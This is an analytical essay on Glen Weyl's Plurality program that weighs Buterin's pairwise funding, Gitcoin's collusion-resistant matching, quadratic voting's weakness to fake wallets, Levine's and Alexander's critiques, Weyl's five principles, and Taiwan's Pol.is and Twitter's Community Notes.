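Somebody still has to work out who is connected to whom, and people can disguise their ties. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin warns that if an algorithm judged connections from Twitter posts, people would tailor their posts, or use bots, to look unrelated. He would rather use the votes themselves as evidence. In his scheme, each pair of voters shares one vote, which the system splits among the issues they agree on.

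He illustrates this with five voters. Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, while David and Eve agree only on issue C. On a plain count, "yes" wins issue C by three votes to two. Under the pairwise count, David and Eve put their pair's whole vote on "no". The pairs among Alice, Bob and Charlie must spread their votes over many issues and together can put only 11/12 of a vote on "yes", so "no" wins.

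This stops a crude attacker whose accounts all vote alike. But one person with two accounts could copy David and Eve by voting opposite ways on everything except C. The opposing votes would cancel out, which wouldn't matter to an attacker who cared only about C.

Buterin's pairwise method for funding is harder to fool in this way. The ordinary formula in effect pays 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for each pair of contributors i and j to a project. He multiplies that payment by

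k = M / (M + T)

where T adds up √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both people support, and M is an amount the sponsor chooses. The more two people fund the same things, the smaller k becomes, and no pair can ever extract more than 2M. If M is $10, the subsidies change as follows.

| Attack | Ordinary subsidy | Pairwise subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 accounts give $1 million each | $2,000,000 | $20 |
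| 100 accounts give $1 each | $9,900 | $9,000 |
| 1,000 accounts give $1 each | $999,000 | $908,182 |

The method works very well against a few rich colluders but is nearly useless against a crowd of small fake accounts. A smaller M would reduce the last two figures, but it would also reduce the subsidies of honest donors. Buterin concedes that an attacker's gain still grows with the square of the number of accounts, when ideally it would grow only linearly.

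One reader of Buterin's proposal worried that it would penalize people who have no contact with each other but all care about climate change. Buterin granted that the method penalizes strong preferences even when they are genuine, but argued that it also stops subsidizing tribalism, since close groups already have ways to organize and need outside money less. Another reader described two conspirators who each promote a different sham project to innocent donors and never fund the same one. Buterin agreed that this would work and doubted that any funding rule could prevent it.

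### What happened at Gitcoin

The pairwise method also fails Miller, Weyl and Erichsen's formal test of collusion resistance. They designed a rule that passes several such tests, but Gitcoin's experience shows how hard it is to keep that kind of guarantee in practice.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe a first version that took an extra square root of contributions, shrinking them, whenever donors' social groups overlapped. The groups overlapped so much that this version often shrank every contribution, and projects ended up with nearly equal amounts. Staff, organizers and grantees complained that good projects no longer stood out, and the designers gave up the guarantee.

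It was also hard to find out who belonged to which group, because only about 20 percent of donors had published relevant records of events they had attended or organizations they had joined. Gitcoin also tried sorting donors by the exact set of projects they supported, but dropped that too. With 20 projects there are more than a million possible sets, so a fraudster could put every fake account in a different group by adding small donations to other projects.

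The version it kept treats the donors to each project as a group. For every two groups, it pays a project a subsidy only if the project has money both from people who belong only to the first and from people who belong only to the second. One hundred fake accounts that fund only their owner's project earn no subsidy. If each also gives $1 to one of ten other projects, with ten accounts per project, the formula yields a raw subsidy of $450, far below $9,900. But the rule also penalizes donors who study the projects independently and reach the same conclusions, as one organizer complained.

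Gitcoin introduced the approach in late 2023. Organizers used it, alone or blended with the old formula, in 32 of 38 rounds, which gave away about $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer organizers, and all eight thought it distributed money better than the old formula. Six had complained that the old formula turned into a popularity contest or rewarded the best-known projects, and one who had worried about fraud said the new formula helped. Half the organizers feared that it gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed extra subsidy.

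The best practical evidence for Weyl's revised approach is that organizers chose the new rule, though this evidence comes from the rule's own designers, one of whom worked part-time at Gitcoin. The choice shows that organizers preferred the rule, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how much money fraudsters took before and after the change. The designers did not measure this. Even a fall in fraud would be hard to attribute to the formula, because Gitcoin also uses separate tools against fake accounts.

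### Who counts as a person?

Where nobody checks identity, the results are much worse. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies online organizations in which people vote with digital tokens. They normally give one vote per token. Under a quadratic rule, a wallet with w tokens would get √w votes, and nothing would stop a rich holder from splitting tokens among several wallets to get more votes.

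Some designers hope that transaction fees will make it too expensive to split tokens across many wallets. Suppose each extra wallet costs c tokens. An attacker with a tokens does best by opening a/(2c) wallets, which gives a/(2√c) votes. With 10,000 tokens and a fee of 0.01, that is 50,000 votes, compared with 100 from a single wallet. Higher fees lower the total, but an attacker with twice the tokens still gets twice the votes, which restores the advantage of wealth that the square root was meant to reduce.

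Bennett and colleagues recalculated 50 real votes in five large organizations and found that taking over a quadratic vote would have been 1,172 to 4,039 times cheaper than taking over the existing one-token-one-vote ballot. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker could have captured a vote for about $75,000 instead of $300 million. Quadratic voting reduces the votes of honest holders who keep their tokens in one wallet to the square root of their holdings, so the attacker has far fewer votes to beat. These are simulations, but they rule out quadratic voting by wallet alone for anything valuable. They don't contradict Weyl's theory, since he and Lalley had warned against high-stakes use without verified identities.

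Weyl and Tang want people to establish identity through many social ties. Friends, schools, doctors and governments could each vouch for what they already know about a person, with no central agency watching everyone. One person or institution that vouched dishonestly would then do limited damage. Weyl and Tang distrust systems built on a single biometric check. If administrators run the check constantly, they can track people, and if they run it only when someone opens an account, people can steal or sell the account afterward.

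Buterin likes the approach but thinks it suits recovering a lost password better than voting. Someone who chooses the wrong friends to help with recovery mostly hurts themselves, while a vote requires the whole community to agree on who its members are. A partial answer is to give each account a degree of trust instead of a simple yes or no, and to weight its votes accordingly.

Even perfect identification of voters would not prevent bribery, because real people can sell their votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews work by Tamai and Kasahara, who found in numerical examples that quadratic voting limits the power of large token holders but is more vulnerable to bribery than one token, one vote. They propose requiring people to lock up their tokens to vote. A secret ballot would also help, but it is difficult to combine with a correlation discount. Cryptographers can add up encrypted votes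 without reading them, but a discount based on how people vote requires comparing individual ballots.

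## Is the program too vague to put into practice?

Levine's main objection to *Radical Markets* was that most of the book is too poorly thought out to count as a serious plan of action, apart from its proposal for dealing with big investors that hold shares in competing companies. This objection would hold even if nobody cheated.

He contrasts the book with the work of economists who match patients to kidney donors. The profession already had a good method for assigning new doctors to hospitals, but these economists built another for kidneys because the problem was different. He thinks Posner and Weyl took one simple auction and applied it almost everywhere.

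### The self-assessed tax

Levine's argument about the tax on self-declared property prices illustrates his point. Posner and Weyl expect the threat of a forced sale to stop owners from setting their price too low, and the tax to stop them from setting it too high. The property scholar Lee Anne Fennell notes in *Property Attachments* that scholars had discussed such schemes for decades, but she considers this one unique in its breadth.

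Levine replies that for actively traded assets, the scheme finds a price that everyone already knows. If a share trades at $100, an owner who declares $90 will lose it to someone who resells it for $100, while declaring $110 means paying extra tax for no benefit. Everyone therefore declares about $100, which the tax office could have looked up. Levine would prefer an ordinary wealth tax on market prices, with self-assessment only for a few items that are hard to price, according to progress.org's encyclopedia entry *Radical Markets* (2026), which a language model wrote.

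Self-assessment could do more for houses and family businesses, but the details are harder to work out there. Suppose the tax is 2.5 percent a year and an owner who declares an honest price has a 5 percent chance of a forced sale each year. Adding a dollar to the price costs the owner 2.5 cents in tax and brings in an average of 5 cents from a possible sale. The higher price also puts off a few buyers, but an owner who has named an honest price is equally happy to keep the property, so the owner overstates. If the chance of a sale is only 1 percent, the same tax leads the owner to understate. Owners are honest only when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale, which differs greatly between a family home and a delivery van. A government would need many different rates or would have to accept distorted prices.

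Hitzig and Weyl defended the tax against another critic in *A Crossroads, Not an Island*, citing academic studies that suggest it would come close to making some people better off and nobody worse off. Weyl was harder on the book in his 2020 self-criticism, admitting that he and Posner had justified the tax with "quite vague" references to the value that communities create, then left communities out of the design. He said that in the visa chapter they had left it to the market to determine how sponsors would find and vet migrants. He even criticized the antitrust chapter, the part of the book that Levine liked, for ignoring economies of scale and treating market power as if it came from nowhere.

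Weyl's response to Levine's review was much less specific. In his reply to Alexander, he called the review a perfect example of the spirit he had been writing against. He could have read it as a working paper, *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl* (2019), which came out three months before the technocracy essay. Levine ends by telling readers to listen to real market designers, which is the deference to experts that Weyl attacks. That explains Weyl's irritation, but it doesn't answer the argument about the tax. The two men also disagree less than they seem to. Levine wants designers to study each problem closely, and Weyl thinks they can't do that without hearing from people outside their profession.

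### Five questions in one word

Alexander makes a similar complaint about Weyl's criticism of experts. On Astral Codex Ten, he argues that Weyl's word "technocracy" runs together five separate questions:

- Does somebody plan the system from above, or does it grow from below?
- Does a fixed rule make the decisions, or does human judgment?
- Is power autocratic or democratic?
- Do experts or the public have more say?
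- Do planners consult the people their decisions will affect?

Public support, consultation with the people affected, and reliance on judgment over fixed rules don't always go together. A farm regulation may be popular with the public even though nobody asked a farmer. Neoreactionaries, who want authoritarian government, share Weyl's preference for judgment but reject his support for democracy. Someone who merely opposes technocracy hasn't said which of these things to change, and Alexander sums up the position as "technocracy bad, details to be provided later".

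Alexander is most interested in whether to rely on rules or judgment. He defends rules because they limit what a biased person can do. American politicians often draw bizarrely shaped electoral districts that protect their own party. A short algorithm that divides a state into compact polygons might slightly favor one party, but much less than a partisan mapmaker could. Anyone can also inspect the algorithm, unlike a mapmaker's intuition.

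Compact districts can still produce lopsided results. In a state with five districts of 100 voters each, one party might have 90 supporters in the city district and 40 in each of the other four. It would have half the state's voters but win only one of the five seats, even if nobody intended this. Alexander's rule removes most of the opportunity for cheating, but somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable.

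Alexander also cites research in which an algorithm for diagnosing psychosis beat doctors. Doctors who could consult and overrule the algorithm still usually did worse than the algorithm alone. He says he doesn't know whether this carries over to social policy. It may not, because researchers can check a diagnosis later, while people may never agree on what a good electoral map looks like.

In his reply, Weyl objects more to how designers introduce rules than to the rules themselves. Before anyone adopts a mechanism, he wants the public to discuss it in terms that people with different values can accept. He also denies that "mechanism" refers to a neutral alternative to judgment, because he thinks groups use the word to claim that only their own way of reasoning is free of bias.

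This is a fair point about who chooses the rule, but it is a weak answer to the districting example. A published algorithm gives the public something definite to argue about, which Weyl should welcome by his own standards.

### Optimality, fidelity and legibility

Those standards come from the technocracy essay, where Weyl asks designers to balance legibility to outsiders against optimality and fidelity. Optimality is how well a system performs within the designer's model, and fidelity is how closely the formal system matches the world. Alexander points out that the political scientist James C. Scott, whose work Weyl draws on, uses "legibility" to mean almost the opposite, which is how easily planners can understand the society they govern.

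Improving on one of Weyl's goals usually means doing worse on another. He would accept a small loss of legibility, if designers can soon repair it, for a large improvement in fidelity or optimality. One of his models is 99DOTS, a cheap system that uses pill packaging to check that patients finish their medicine. Earlier programs had tried expensive surveillance.

Weyl's own voting rules show how hard it is to balance fidelity with simplicity. Under quadratic voting, people can work out from a short price list what their votes will cost and how much they will count. A correlation discount improves fidelity, because real voters have friends and allies. But each ballot's weight then depends on how other people voted or whom the voter knows, so voters can no longer work out their influence in advance. In 2022 Weyl called such complexity perhaps the most serious challenge to Plurality. He hoped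 that education and good interfaces would help, and noted that people already put up with equally baffling systems, such as opaque statistical methods. This last point fits poorly with his criticism of economists for auctions that outsiders can't follow.

Weyl doesn't say how much legibility a given gain in fidelity is worth, and he doubts that anyone could write a formula for it. He mentions a proposed definition of "obvious" mechanisms that would class chess as obvious and ordinary conversation as extremely complicated. A town council choosing a voting rule would still need a way to tell whether a rule was too complicated. It could at least explain the rule to a sample of residents and see whether they could predict how their ballots would affect the result.

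The blog essay *On Scott contra Weyl* agrees with Weyl that simple rules are important but calls the hope of achieving both fidelity and legibility "a pipe dream". That criticism is too strong, since Weyl asks for a compromise between the two. The essay also says that most citizens don't want officials to consult them about questions they find boring, which is a real problem for a program that relies on the public to catch experts' mistakes.

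The LessWrong post *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* accuses Weyl of the technocracy he criticizes, because he signed a Harvard pandemic plan that relied on officials and announced an emerging consensus about what to do. Commenters replied that the post misread the plan, which also called for faster vaccine research and left room for local decisions.

### What the principles of Plurality decide

In a 2022 essay on what he wanted in place of technocracy, Weyl admitted that his position was "a bit vague" and that people might confuse it with views he didn't want to defend. He offered five principles to make it more definite. Ride-hailing in Taiwan, where companies like Uber competed with taxis, is a useful test of how much the principles settle.

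| Principle | Meaning | What it implies for ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Groups have a standing of their own, beyond that of their members | Taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and passengers each have a say as groups, though it is unclear whether companies do |
| Subsidiarity | Groups control matters that mainly concern them | Very little, since fares and safety concern everyone |
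| Neutrality | The rules between groups favor none of them | Taxi companies can't write the rules alone, but each side may consider different rules neutral |
| Cooperation across diversity | Support from different groups counts for more than the same number of supporters from one group | A rule that drivers and passengers both accept beats one that only passengers want |
| Adaptation | The list of recognized groups changes with society | Ride-hailing drivers get a say although older taxi laws never mentioned them |

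Recognition and adaptation help decide who takes part. Only cooperation across diversity helps much in choosing between proposals. Weyl also gives it the most support, with seven formal models that he thinks all point toward it.

One of these models comes from the mathematician Lionel Penrose, who argued in 1946 that a delegation's voting power should be proportional to the square root of the population it represents. A country of 64 million people would get eight times the votes of a country of 1 million, rather than 64 times as many or the same number. The rule is precise, but it assumes that people make up their minds independently. Weyl grants that they don't, and that a fair weighting would therefore be considerably more complicated.

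A deeper problem is that the models are designed for different questions. Some treat votes as evidence about what is true. If three witnesses all got their story from the same newspaper, a judge should count them as little more than one witness. But votes also express needs, and three patients with the same disease each need treatment. Discounting people who agree makes sense when their votes are evidence but may be unjust when they express needs. Weyl's principle doesn't specify whether to treat a given vote as evidence or as an expression of need, and most political votes are both.

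Weyl raises the charge of vagueness himself, under the heading "Is Plurality underspecified?". He worries that pluralists may not stand for anything definite, and that technical elites could exploit the flexibility by designing systems that look neutral but favor themselves. He hopes that a small number of designs will work well under several of his models. Pluralists could then disagree about which to use while agreeing that all of them beat the usual alternatives, which would leave less room for manipulation. This would be a good answer if such designs existed, but in the essay Weyl says only that he is "cautiously optimistic".

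### Buterin's doubts

Even readers who like the program may accept only parts of it. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin says the label sometimes seems to be an "umbrella" for very different ideas. Believing that healthy relationships matter is quite different from believing that a voting system should measure how closely people are connected. Someone could want to use a version of quadratic funding to subsidize cooperation between countries and still think great works of art need a single author.

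Buterin attributes some of this to the book's many contributors. Puja Ohlhaver, for instance, wrote much of the material on correlation discounts, and her interests differ from Weyl's and Tang's. He doesn't consider the mixture fatal, since nineteenth-century liberalism also combined two separable ideas, democracy and markets. But liberals could point to existing parliaments and markets, while several of Plurality's central mechanisms have had only small trials.

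The general philosophy can also support opposite conclusions. A pluralist might defend billionaires as a check on the state, or want to break up their fortunes because those fortunes concentrate power. The role of nation-states is similarly unclear. Weyl denies that the nation should be at the center of politics, but several of his favorite examples, including the European Union, give nations their own votes. To settle such cases, a pluralist needs to judge how much power each group has and how accountable it is to its members.

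Buterin's other main criticism is that the book and related writings don't really have a notion of better and worse ideas. They emphasize the benefits of combining more perspectives, even though some perspectives are mistaken. He thinks prediction markets could help, because people who bet on false beliefs lose money. An ordinary prediction market treats $1 million from one person the same as $1 million from a million people, so he suggests giving each person a betting subsidy to broaden participation. A community would still need another way to choose its goals, because prediction markets can only test forecasts.

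Buterin uses the Taiwanese app Message Checker to show what the philosophy can add to a practical decision. Google had announced an Android feature that would listen to phone calls for signs of fraud, without sending the audio off the phone. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, was among those who objected, and Buterin understood her to fear that it could lead to something more oppressive. Message Checker has separate filters for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors, so someone who distrusts one can turn it off and keep the rest. This is a specific design choice with a clear reason, although one company makes all the filters and Buterin would prefer an open market for them.

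### The record in Taiwan and on Twitter

Pol.is, which Taiwan's vTaiwan process used to consult the public on ride-hailing, comes closest to putting cooperation across diversity into practice. Participants submit statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people with similar votes into opinion clusters.

Suppose 700 participants fall into one cluster and 300 into another. One proposal wins 90 percent of the first cluster and 10 percent of the second, for 660 votes. A rival wins 60 percent of each, for 600 votes. A plain count favors the first proposal, but a method that measures agreement between clusters favors the rival.

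According to Buterin, Taiwan used Pol.is to help agree on rules for ride-hailing. That answers the claim that nobody could put such ideas into practice. Judging whether the rules worked would require evidence about fares, safety and drivers' incomes, preferably with the same evidence from places that made their rules in the usual way. The points of agreement that Pol.is finds may also be shared mistakes or statements too bland to settle anything.

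Taiwan's "fork-and-merge" approach to public services is easier to judge. Civic programmers built alternative versions of government websites, which people could reach by changing the "o" in the address to a zero. On one, citizens could explore the budget and discuss individual items. Tang says many of these projects became so popular that ministries merged the code into their official sites. Officials could see a working version and how people responded to it before adopting anything, so adoption is better evidence than usual. But the account comes from Tang, who helped lead the work, and popularity doesn't show that budgets improved.

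These projects also don't depend on quadratic formulas or correlation discounts. Taiwan had begun the work before Weyl wrote down his five principles, and *Plurality* drew on that work. Taiwan's successes are therefore better evidence for open, participatory government than for the newer mechanisms in the book.

Community Notes, Twitter's system for adding corrections and context to posts, has reached far more people. Anyone can propose a note, and the system shows those that get high ratings from people who disagree about most other notes. Buterin attributes much of its success to the "unfair advantage" of starting on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. YouTube later announced plans for a similar feature. The adoption is impressive, but companies may choose such a system because it is cheap or spares them from judging disputes themselves.

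To show that Community Notes works, researchers would have to check whether the notes are accurate, whether they appear before most people have seen the post, and whether readers then share fewer false claims. Notes can be slow to appear because each one needs approval from people on different sides. Buterin suggests adding prediction markets so that people can flag posts likely to receive a note. The design may also leave a falsehood uncorrected if one side firmly believes it, since that side will rate the correction badly.

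*Plurality* does set some measurable goals, including a 10 percent rise in economic output and two more decades of human life. These goals are too large and distant to test a voting rule or a website. A better approach is to try new institutions first in cities, companies, churches and unions, as Weyl recommends. Hanson adds that an idea should succeed in small trials before anyone attempts a larger one. He has complained that Weyl portrayed him as eager to put untested theory straight into practice.
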